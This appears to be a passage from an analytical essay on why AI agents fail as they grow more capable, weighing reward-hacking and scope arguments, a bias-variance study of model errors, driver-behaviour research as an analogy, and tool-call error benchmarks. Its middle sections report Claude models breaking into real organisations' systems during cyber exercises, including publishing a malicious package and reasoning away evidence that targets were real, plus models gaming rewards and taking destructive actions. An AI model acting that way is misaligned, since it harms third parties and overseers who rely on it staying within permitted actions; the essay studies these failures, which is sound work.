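The substitution argument applies only if the check wrongly passes some shortcuts, and not every flawed check does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automatic checks, finds that random errors mostly slow learning down, and that the serious trouble comes from wrong passes that the model can learn to bring about. A check that randomly rejects some good work may waste computing time, but it doesn't teach the model a particular way to cheat.

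Ordinary training tasks may also contain fewer usable loopholes than the argument assumes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared coding training that rewarded cheating with ordinary training, on tasks that nobody had deliberately made easy to cheat on. It then gave two models impossible programming problems, whose tests conflicted with the instructions. After ordinary training, both models cheated less than before on one set of problems. On the other set, they cheated in 0.5 and 6.4 percent of cases, compared with 52 and 13 percent after the training that rewarded cheating. So outcome-based training doesn't always make models cheat more, although the 6.4 percent was higher than that model's rate before training.

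Developers can also penalise violations directly. Shen calculates that the penalty must exceed the difference in reward between the best shortcut and the best permitted strategy. If the best permitted strategy scores 0.7 and the best shortcut scores 1.0, any penalty above 0.3 gives the permitted strategy the higher reward.

Shen used a penalty of 1 and could detect every violation, because the rules were part of the simulated environment. A monitor in ordinary training will miss some. If it detects only one violation in five, a penalty of 1 reduces the reward for a shortcut by 0.2 on average, so a shortcut that adds 0.3 still increases the total reward. The penalty would also favour shortcuts that the monitor tends to miss.

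Anthropic tried to remove that incentive when it adjusted the training of Mythos Preview. It added environments that penalise acts such as gaining unauthorised privileges and cleaning up destructively. These environments give no reward for finishing the task, so the model gains nothing there by breaking a rule less visibly.

Li and Shi found that task success fell to zero in every run where the penalty was the only signal. The easiest way to avoid a forbidden action is to do nothing. Anthropic added its new environments to a larger training programme that does reward finished work, which may be enough to prevent this.

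In a test with shell commands, Li and Shi combined a task reward with a penalty for breaking rules and a credit for compliant actions. This training led to 0.66 destructive actions per attempt, compared with 3.71 when training on the outcome alone. Task success was about the same, at roughly one attempt in ten. The rules covered commands such as deleting whole folders or dropping a database, regardless of why the model issued them, so the penalty may have reduced slips as well as violations. Like Shen, Li and Shi used small models.

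Training against violations can also carry over to new situations. Shen tested the trained models on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the requirements for evidence changed mid-task. The model trained with the penalty finished the work without a violation in 89.1 percent of attempts, compared with 53.1 percent for the model trained on the task reward alone.

Rewarded shortcuts may also explain less of the bad behaviour than the argument implies. In its risk report, Anthropic says that successful reward hacks may have played some part in Mythos Preview's reckless acts, but it attributes the acts primarily to accidental misgeneralisation, meaning that the model applied lessons from training in situations where they didn't fit. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* accepts that models can learn to game their rewards, and finds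 the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions.

*SpecBench* (2026) found smaller signs of reward hacking in stronger models, and *EvilGenie* (2025) found a similar decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. These findings count against the substitution argument, which in its simple form predicts that stronger models will cheat more, but not against the scope argument, which already assumes that violations become rarer.

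### When scope fails

The scope argument is much weaker if access doesn't widen. Suppose each violation in the table's last row still did 50 units of harm instead of 200. Violations would then do 25 units of harm in total instead of 100, and total harm would fall from 100 to 30. An organisation could get this result by giving a better agent the same permissions and supervision as the old one.

Developers do sometimes restrict access. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview for general use and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. For the first time, it also kept a new model out of its internal coding agents during a 24-hour review. After that, however, Mythos Preview did much of the company's coding and data generation, often as an autonomous agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only during this internal use, because the review had not tested the model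 hard enough on long tasks.

Care could also improve faster than scope widens. In the invented example, if the violation rate fell by nine-tenths instead of half, total harm would be 25 units even if each violation caused 200. Anthropic similarly says that its progress on safeguards has to accelerate as capabilities grow, because a much more capable model with the same inclinations as Mythos Preview would probably pose a higher risk.

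Wider scope can make outcomes better as well as worse. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) study when a person should delegate decisions to an agent in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They point out that an agent's "reach", the set of actions open to it, changes which problems it meets. A person might trust an agent's judgement on any given problem and still be wise not to delegate, because the agent would run into worse problems than the person would. But an agent with somewhat different aims can be worth using if its abilities lead to much better opportunities. The harm formula includes only losses, so a rise in total harm doesn't show that people would have been better off with the weaker agent.

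Whether users give agents more access will depend partly on what they see, and a run of successes can mislead them. If failures are independent, a user who gives the first-generation agent in the table 1,000 tasks has about a 37 percent chance of seeing no violation. With the next-generation agent in the scope case, the chance is about 61 percent. Most users of the next-generation agent would therefore see no violations and could use that record to justify giving it more access, although the expected harm from violations would be twice as high as with the first-generation agent.

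## The view that the remaining failures are honest mistakes

The harm formula in the last section had terms for slips and violations but none for mistakes. A third view holds that mistakes matter most, because a highly capable agent seldom fumbles a command or breaks a rule that it knows applies. On this view, the agent fails because people send it into situations that nothing has prepared it for, where it misunderstands what is going on and acts skillfully on that misunderstanding. Reason calls such failures knowledge-based mistakes.

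### Skilled action on a false picture

Training gives an agent many routines that work in familiar settings. On a system it has never seen, those routines may not apply, and it then has to rely on what it can infer. Reason describes a human parallel in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. One of his basic rules of error management is that "the best people can make the worst errors", partly because they try new techniques that push the limits of existing practice.

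Skill also makes an agent's mistaken beliefs more dangerous. A less capable agent that mistakes a live system for a copy may get stuck before it does much damage, whereas a more capable one will complete the task. The agent that followed the Windows junctions into live files is an example.

Such mistakes are hard for the agent to catch because its actions match its plan. Suppose an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy. It can do a trial run, read the list of tables it is about to delete, find the tables it expected, and delete them.

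New information may not help either, because the agent interprets it in light of the picture it already has. Reason traces this confirmation bias in people partly to the small size of the conscious workspace, which is easily overloaded. A language model's context holds far more, but what the model wrote early in a task stays there and influences how it continues. Greater capability could make the problem worse, because a more capable agent may be better at explaining away evidence that contradicts its picture.

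People in a new situation usually learn by trial and error. James Reason compares their errors to runway markers, which show how far one may go. Trial and error works only while errors do little harm, and an agent with access to live systems may not discover that it misunderstood the situation until it has caused damage.

### The "hot mess" study

If the remaining failures all served a fixed purpose, we would expect an agent that repeats a task to go wrong in much the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this is true. The idea behind the title comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who observed that most work on the risk of misaligned AI assumes a smart AI will not be a hot mess as people are. Sohl-Dickstein asked separate groups of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. The entities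 ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings were only people's impressions, while the 2026 study measured the models directly.

It generally ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model errs the same way every time, to 1, where all its errors are inconsistent.

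In the coding tasks, which are the simplest example, the study scored each software test as 1 if the agent's code passed and 0 if it failed, and measured error as the squared distance from 1. If the code fails a test in a fraction *p* of attempts, the average error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Attempts that fail the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
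|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. All date from 2025 and have since been overtaken. They repaired real software, answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and answered questions about how they would behave in situations such as being disconnected.

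The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about as accurate.

Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent errors were. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of increasing size to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned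 to pursue it reliably. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent can't do this with irreversible actions such as deleting a database. Larger reasoning budgets also helped slightly in most models.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. That counts against the idea that most failures come from a stable hidden aim, but it doesn't show that the failures are mistakes. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Reason would call that a failure of attention, not a mistake in planning.

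### Why variance is not a slip, nor bias a violation

Bias and variance describe how failures are spread over repeated attempts, while Reason's classes describe how a particular failure came about. Failures in any of Reason's classes can contribute to bias, variance or both.

Suppose an agent knowingly edits the tests in one attempt out of ten, always for the same reason. If we score these violations the way the study scored failed tests, nine-tenths of the error is variance, even though every violation is deliberate.

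Slips can also be consistent. Reason estimates that about 40 percent of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", in which a familiar routine takes over. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. An agent that writes a familiar path out of habit could likewise slip the same way on every run. Mistakes can be just as consistent, because agents given the same false information tend to draw the same false conclusion.

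The table also shows that rare failures look inconsistent almost automatically. When a model's failure rate on a test falls from 50 to 10 percent, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even if the cause of the failures is the same. Error-incoherence can therefore rise with capability without more capable models being more confused. This arithmetic doesn't explain the result on length, since models fail more often on the harder questions that take longer. That result might instead arise because some questions have only one or two answers that a short argument can support, but many that a long argument can support. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers, whichever model was answering.

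The word "incoherence" is misleading because it suggests confusion within an attempt, whereas the study compares attempts with each other. An agent that single-mindedly pursued one bad plan for ten hours, and a different one on the next run, would score as highly incoherent. Bias is also a poor sign of purpose. A small model that always chooses the same wrong answer to a chemistry question presumably lacks the knowledge rather than intending to be wrong, so the fall in bias as models grow is weak evidence about their aims.

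The study also provides little evidence for or against the substitution argument. Hägele and colleagues believe that, on their tasks, training rewarded roughly what people wanted. Where training rewards something else, they worry that the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink, so they think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

### The breaches at three organisations

Three real incidents are a better test of the honest-mistake view. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario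 and retrieve hidden information.

The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where they could search. But they did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The models also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released versions.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and mistook it for the target. It obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

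Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When automated security scanners installed the package, the model mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

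The third model, built for internal research, lost its assigned target partway through and went looking for it online. It tested whether the internet it had reached was real and decided it was a complete replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems, which it thought were other competitors' targets. Later it recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

Anthropic's first interpretation was similar to the honest-mistake view. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models held a false belief that came from their instructions. It also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped, but warned against concluding much from three cases.

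On that reading, each breach is a mistake until the model recognises that its target is real, and arguably a violation after that. The prompts contained no rule about which systems were off limits, so the relevant rule is the general one against breaking into other people's systems. Mythos 5 stated a version of this rule itself. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, so it may still have been making a mistake, this time about whether it had permission.

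In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew part of its first account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and was most concerned about Mythos 5. The company showed fresh copies of that model each piece of output from the incident, separately and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1 percent of its actions.

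The researchers also paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, almost none did. If those answers reflect what the model knew, it was aware of a possible harm when it chose the plan but no longer recognised it when it carried the plan out, which in a person we might call wilful blindness. But the answers are uncertain evidence because they changed with the wording of the question and sometimes contradicted each other, and readings of the model's internal activations supported the suspicion only weakly.

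The people who set up the exercises are still partly responsible for the models' misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that telling the models they had no internet access may have led them to doubt that the systems they saw were real. The company now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if a misconfigured network gives the models access, which would make the old wording false.

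Misconfiguration can't explain every case. In separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. Other AI companies have also disclosed cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic included elements of some of them in its later tests.

### What happens when someone corrects the belief

An honest mistake should stop once the agent learns the truth, but a slip or a violation may continue. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models from points in the original runs and changing what they had seen or reasoned up to then.

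| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | The model went ahead much less often |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real | It stopped in 100% of reruns, against 5.5% without the change |
| Internal research model | Only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real | It never attacked the real targets but always looked for simulated ones |
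| Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence, just before it committed to its plan, that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route; in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way |

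Opus 4.7 fits the honest-mistake view best, since information about permission changed what it did. The internal research model also responded to accurate information, but its decision to stop in the original run now looks lucky. In reruns with nothing changed, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, though it might have stopped later.

That model also seems to have had a motive to believe it was in a simulation. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where its target had gone down and offered it a way to end the task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. An agent that must keep going needs a target it is allowed to attack, and it can treat a target as allowed if it believes everything is simulated.

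Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest to defend as an honest mistake. Stronger evidence changed what the model said about the target far more than what it did. Its behaviour also partly resembled a lapse. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder came last, but in only 40 percent when three turns of its own activity followed.

Even telling an agent the truth outright is an imperfect test, because an agent that had been avoiding the truth would lose its excuse and might stop as promptly as one that had honestly missed it. Tests in a simulated copy of the incident have the opposite weakness, because Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions there only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

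A more informative test would compare how much evidence an agent needs before it stops with how much an observer with no task to finish needs. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 come close to such observers, but they hadn't read the prompt, which described everything as simulated. Part of the gap between 79 and 1 percent may therefore reflect reasonable trust in the prompt. A fairer comparison would give a second copy the prompt and the whole record up to each point, and ask it only whether the targets are real. If the observer is fooled for as long as the agent was, the mistake was probably honest. If it recognises the targets as real much earlier, the agent's commitment to its task probably sustained the false belief.

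## What driver studies show about errors, violations, experience and crashes

The closest human evidence on whether skill removes errors but leaves violations comes from studies of drivers. Drivers gain skill over months and years, they make unintended errors and also break rules on purpose, and researchers can count the resulting crashes.

### The questionnaire and its first results

Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, asked 520 drivers how often they did various things wrong. Their 50-item survey, the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ), became a standard tool and now has many versions. One item is "Hit something when reversing that you had not previously seen" (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015, *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*). *Novice drivers' individual trajectories of driver behavior over the first three years* (Roman, Poulter and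 colleagues, 2015) used a version in which errors include missing a give-way sign, slips include getting into the wrong lane at a junction, and violations include speeding, following too closely and giving chase to another driver. Drivers answer on a six-point scale from "never" to "nearly all the time".

Researchers sort the answers by factor analysis or a similar method, starting from the correlations between every pair of items. If drivers who admit to speeding also tend to admit to following too closely, but miss no more signs than anyone else, then speeding and close following go into one group, called a factor, and missed signs go into another. The researchers then name each factor based on the items in it. Factor analysis therefore shows which behaviours occur in the same people, but not what a driver was thinking at the time.

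Reason and his co-authors found three factors, which they called violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women, while women reported more harmless lapses, though the researchers noted that women may just have been more honest about them. The team took these results as evidence that errors and violations have different psychological causes. A DBQ "error" can be a slip or a mistake, so DBQ errors do not correspond exactly to execution errors.

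Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995) surveyed more than 1,600 drivers for *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* and found the same three types of behaviour: errors, lapses and violations. Drivers who reported more violations were more likely to have accidents, but those who reported more errors or lapses were not.

Together, the two surveys suggested that violations decline with age while errors persist, and that only violations predict crashes. Later research has weakened the conclusions about both errors and violations.

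### Two small correlations, close together

In 2010, Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They identified 174 studies that used the DBQ, and de Winter, in *Using driver behaviour to predict accidents*, puts the total sample at more than 45,000 respondents. The table gives their main result, together with later figures from de Winter and colleagues' 2015 paper. (One passage of that paper swaps the two 2010 figures by mistake.)

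| What the researchers compared with DBQ scores | Correlation with violations | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that drivers reported, 2010 meta-analysis | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Crashes that drivers reported, 2015 update | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Crashes that 975 new drivers reported, four surveys combined | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Crashes in official or company records | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Measured driving speed | 0.24 | −0.08 |

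The correlation of 0.13 between violations and crashes is small, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose that 30 percent of drivers report a crash, which is close to the average in the samples that gave this figure. If DBQ scores follow a bell curve, about 35 percent of the half with more violations would report a crash, compared with 25 percent of the other half. Dividing the same drivers by their errors, which have a correlation of 0.09 with crashes, would give about 33 and 27 percent, so violations are only a slightly better predictor.

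De Winter and colleagues argue that any correlation with crashes has to be small, because crashes are rare and partly a matter of luck. They simulated five million drivers who differed in their underlying tendency to crash, and calculated how well a perfect measure of that tendency would predict the number of crashes each driver had. The answer depends on *m*, the average number of crashes per driver:

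*highest possible correlation = √(m ÷ (m + 1))*

In this simulation, where *m* is the average number of crashes per driver, differences in the tendency to crash add *m*² to the variance in crash numbers, and luck adds *m*. A perfect measure of that tendency would therefore have a correlation with crash numbers equal to the square root of *m*²/(*m*² + *m*). When people report on three years, a typical average is half a crash per driver, which limits the correlation to 0.58.

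A correlation of 0.13 looks less weak when compared with that limit. The limit is lower when drivers have had less time to crash, which helps explain why the correlations rose when de Winter and colleagues combined four surveys of the same 975 drivers. The single surveys had averaged 0.14 for violations and 0.11 for errors. But the rarity of crashes lowers both correlations alike, so it doesn't support the idea that only violations matter.

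Analysing both scales together gives a better argument for that idea. Among the 975 drivers, those who reported more violations also tended to report more errors (a correlation of 0.52), so errors might seem to predict crashes only because they accompany violations. De Winter and colleagues estimated the two effects on crashes together, adjusting for age, sex and mileage. The standardised weight was 0.20 for violations and 0.08 for errors. When they replaced the raw figures with ranks to limit the influence of extreme values, the weight for errors fell to 0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. They advise caution about this result because some people may give high answers to everything, which could by itself make the two scales overlap.

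The link between errors and crashes may also look weak because drivers report their errors inaccurately. Unintentional human error contributes to about half of road accidents, according to research that de Winter and colleagues cite. But people are poor at estimating how many errors they make, since errors are unintended and often go unnoticed. A driver may never find out about a missed give-way sign but usually knows about speeding. The questionnaire could therefore understate the link with crashes more for errors than for violations.

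### The dispute over self-reports

The researcher Anders af Wåhlberg objects that most of these studies rely on drivers to report both their behaviour and their crashes. Someone who is candid or has a good memory may report more of both. That would produce a correlation between violations and crashes even if violations never caused a crash.

*The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* found that, in four samples of private and professional drivers, the questionnaire predicted self-reported crashes but not recorded ones. In *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015) repeated an earlier meta-analysis with many unpublished results added. They found much larger correlations in studies of self-reported crashes than in studies of recorded ones, and concluded that the true correlation between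 violations and crashes is probably below 0.07. Violations also predicted crashes strongly only where crashes rose strongly with mileage, so mileage may explain part of the link.

De Winter and colleagues reply that official records contain too few crashes for a fair test. With 0.16 recorded crashes per driver, a typical three-year figure, even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only 0.37. In one study of 651 motorcycle riders, only 24 had a crash on the police record. The table's averages for recorded crashes also come from only seven samples for violations and four for errors. But this reply doesn't work well against the study of four samples, where the records showed more crashes on average than the drivers' own reports.

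Evidence from outside the questionnaire better supports the link between violations and crashes. Drivers who admit to more violations do drive faster when researchers measure their speed, so the scale reflects some real behaviour. De Winter and colleagues also cite two American analyses in which traffic citations correlated with police-recorded crashes at 0.12 and 0.17, about the same as the figure from questionnaires. These records don't depend on drivers' memory or honesty, although people who drive more will probably have more citations and more crashes.

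Violations probably have a weak link with crashes. Errors may have an even weaker link, but this is much less certain because the evidence depends on drivers noticing and remembering their own errors.

### Age and experience pull in different directions

Older drivers have usually been driving for longer, so a one-time survey, such as the one in 1990, can't show whether they commit fewer violations because they have matured or because they have had more practice. The difference matters for AI agents, which can become more skilled but do not mature as people do. Researchers can separate age from experience by studying new drivers of different ages.

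Experience makes drivers safer. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2011) summarises several studies in which new drivers' crashes fell sharply over the first 6 to 18 months, whatever age they started. In Britain, the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) found substantially fewer accidents per mile in the second six months after the driving test than in the first six.

If skill removed errors and left violations alone, errors should fall as new drivers gain experience. Roman and colleagues looked for this change in a British study that questioned drivers 6, 12, 24 and 36 months after they passed their test. They analysed the 1,148 people who gave their mileage every time, to allow for how much each person drove. Ordinary violations rose, as expected, but so did aggressive violations, errors and slips. Their reported growth rates imply that ordinary violations rose by roughly 0.4 of a standard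 deviation over the two and a half years, and errors and slips by about 0.2.

The researchers also checked whether the average hid a group of reckless beginners who quickly improved. They found groups with low, moderate and high levels of bad driving, but none that improved. Roman and colleagues also cite a study of more than 13,000 new drivers in Michigan, in which driving offences increased over the first three years. The rise in violations is therefore unlikely to be just a product of the questionnaire.

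The rise in errors is harder to believe because these drivers became much safer. The DBQ may not cover the skills that improve, such as spotting hazards early. Some of the slips it lists, such as finishing a journey with no memory of it, may become more common as driving becomes automatic. The first survey also came six months after the test, by which time much of the improvement may already have happened.

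Rowe, Stride and colleagues (2022), in *Why are newly qualified motorists at high crash risk?*, designed a new questionnaire for those first six months. They surveyed 1,456 drivers aged 17 to 21 about their driving in the previous two weeks. The questions covered risky driving, such as using a handheld phone, and difficulties with skills, such as hill starts, busy junctions and anticipating hazards. Overall, drivers who had held their licence longer reported riskier driving and fewer difficulties, as one would expect if skill removed errors but not violations.

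The pattern disappears when the results are separated by age. The table shows the change, in standard deviations, associated with each extra month of holding a licence. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Age | Number of drivers | Risky driving | Difficulties with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 512 | −0.03 | −0.11* |
| 18 | 522 | 0.03 | −0.07* |
| 19 | 177 | 0.09* | −0.03 |
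| 20 | 157 | 0.15* | 0.02 |
| 21 | 86 | 0.20* | 0.06 |

No single age group clearly showed both a fall in difficulties and a rise in risky driving. Difficulties fell among 17- and 18-year-olds, but their risky driving did not clearly rise. Among 19- to 21-year-olds, risky driving rose without a clear fall in difficulties. The survey also compared different people at one point in time, and the oldest groups were small.

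These studies show that violations can increase as people gain experience, even though they decline over a lifetime, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 1990 result that practice makes drivers more law-abiding. In Parker and colleagues' sample, the correlation between age and violations was −0.44. *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire for older drivers* followed 227 people, aged 77 to 96 by the third yearly survey, and found that violations and lapses declined slightly while errors stayed about the same. These studies don't show errors falling while violations rise in the same drivers.

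As new drivers gain experience, they also have fewer crashes while committing more violations, so a rise in violations need not mean a rise in harm. Rowe and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Frank McKenna in which violations were more closely linked to crashes after six months of driving than after three years. Drivers may develop a skill that makes their violations less dangerous, or they may learn where violations are especially risky and stop committing them there. In the harm formula, the violation rate rises while the average harm per violation falls. Nobody has yet identified the skill responsible, but if agents developed something similar, it would work against both the substitution argument and the scope argument.

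### When training itself makes people bolder

Driver training can be a cleaner test than ordinary experience, which changes many things at once, because training can teach a particular skill while leaving the rest of a person's life much as it was. *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training* (De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues, 2007) cites a 1996 study by Katila and others in which skid-control training helped people handle the car better but also led to more speeding violations. It also cites research showing that drivers with better steering skills take bends faster.

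Both findings suggest that people use some of their extra skill to drive faster rather than keeping it all as a safety margin. This is closer to the substitution argument than anything in the DBQ surveys, but a more skilled driver may still be less likely to crash, even at the higher speed. The mechanism also differs, because in the substitution argument training directly rewards rule-breaking, whereas skid training presumably encourages speeding only by making it feel safer.

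### What carries over to AI agents

Counting errors and violations separately is the most useful practice to carry over to AI agents. In drivers, the two relate differently to age, sex and speed, and a single failure rate would hide those differences. The studies of new drivers also show that greater skill does not automatically reduce violations.

The numbers from driver studies don't apply to agents, because the correlations compare one driver with another, while the question about agents is how harm changes from one generation to the next. Drivers who commit more violations could have more crashes than other drivers even while everyone's crash risk is falling.

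Drivers and AI agents also have different reasons to follow rules. A driver who speeds may be injured, lose a licence or pay for damage, so even a selfish driver has some reason to be careful. An agent that deletes a database faces no comparable loss unless its developers create one through training.

Drivers commit fewer violations by middle age, but AI agents don't grow older as people do, so nobody should expect the same decline from one model to the next. Developers can, however, change a model's inclinations by retraining it, which has no real equivalent for drivers.

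Drivers can feel social pressure to speed, both to impress others and to avoid being looked down on. Rowe and colleagues' measure of risky driving includes statements such as "Speeding makes me look cool". Their questionnaire drew on interviews reported in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* by Day, Thompson and colleagues. Some new drivers in those interviews felt that other motorists looked down on them for being slow, and drove faster than they wanted to. For an AI agent, the nearest counterpart is probably the pressure to finish tasks created by outcome-based training, which may not ease as the agent gains experience.

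Driving changes much less as drivers gain experience than agents' work does as agents become more capable. In Rowe and colleagues' survey, people who had held their licence longer drove slightly more miles and drove more often after dark and on country roads, but each still drove one vehicle on public roads. People can give a more capable agent access to thousands of accounts at once, so the fall in new drivers' crashes is weak evidence that harm from agents will fall too.

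### What an equivalent study of agents would measure

De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues' study is a better model for research on agents than the DBQ because it used driving-simulator records instead of self-reports. Software logged 52 kinds of failure by 520 learners who completed 15 simulator lessons. Factor analysis again produced one group of failures that looked like violations, such as exceeding the motorway speed limit or leaving less than a second to the car in front, and another that looked like errors, such as drifting out of lane. Faster drivers committed more violations but made fewer errors, a pattern for which the self-reports had given only weak evidence.

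The logs could not show what the drivers intended, though. Moving the clutch pedal too quickly, which few people do as a deliberate breach of a rule, was almost as closely tied to the "violations" group as speeding on the motorway. The group may instead reflect a hurried driving style. The researchers also point out that traffic law treats running a red light as a violation even when the driver failed to see it.

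A study of agents would therefore have to classify each failure individually, rather than only looking at which failures occur together. Investigators would use logs, written reasoning and reruns of the episode as evidence. Driver surveys probably undercount errors because drivers overlook many of their own, whereas investigators who rely on logs will probably undercount violations.

Harm should be measured independently of how the act is classified. In the new-driver data, the DBQ item about hitting something while reversing had the strongest correlation with reported accidents (0.31), presumably because it describes an accident. A study of agents would have the same problem if it defined a violation partly by the damage that followed. To avoid this, one group of raters could classify the act without seeing the outcome, and another could assess the damage without knowing what caused it.

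The study would also need an equivalent of mileage. A long task gives an agent more chances to fail than a short one, so researchers should count failures per action as well as per task. They should also record what access the agent had. They would first run several generations of models on the same tasks with the same permissions, to see how the agents had changed. They would then run each model on tasks at the limit of its ability, with the access users would give it, to better estimate the harm it would do in use.

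Capability and training for care are hard to separate in new models, just as age and experience are in drivers, so the study should also include weaker and stronger models that have had the same training for care.

The study would have to be large, because serious harm is rare. Suppose it occurs once in every hundred runs, and agents differ in their tendency to cause it as much as the simulated drivers did. By the formula for drivers, even a perfect measure of that tendency would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with harm in a single run. With 1,000 runs per agent, each agent would cause ten harmful events on average, and the highest possible correlation would rise to about 0.95. A study of drivers could not collect that many crashes per person, but agents can be tested in simulated environments, where their failures hurt no one.

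## Whether execution errors decline as models improve

Nobody seems to have studied whether execution errors decline as models improve, but many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) count some kinds of execution error. The leading models now rarely make some of the crudest errors, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. It is harder to say whether slips and lapses as a whole are becoming rarer, because the errors easiest to count are also the easiest to remove.

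### The usual errors and how researchers count them

An agent can get the format of a tool call wrong, or the tool's name, or the arguments (the values passed to the tool). It might leave out a closing bracket, so the scaffolding can't read the call, or it might call "search_flights" when the only tool available is "find_flights". Wrong arguments are also common. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), which tested agents on travel tasks, found models giving a place name to a tool that needed a latitude and longitude.

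Software can count these errors. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) sorts failed calls by the error message the server returns. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* reports the share of calls whose arguments break the tool's specification, which was 3 to 7 percent for the Ministral 3 models and 33 to 49 percent for the Llama models. That rate leaves out calls the scaffolding couldn't read, so a model that produces many of those could still have a low rate. These checks also miss arguments that are valid but wrong, such as the coordinates of the wrong city.

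Someone has to read the record of a run to find the other common errors, which are repeating a failed action, inventing a tool's output and forgetting an instruction. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 records. The errors included printing a program's entire output despite an instruction to print at most 500 characters, and printing the first 20 characters of a folder listing, one per line, when trying to list the first 20 entries. The researchers had added restrictions to provoke errors, so the average of 5.7 per record is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use.

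Many studies have a language model do this reading, which is cheaper but can be unreliable. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1, the best of the models tested working alone, attributed failures correctly in only 18 percent of cases.

### Which errors have become rarer

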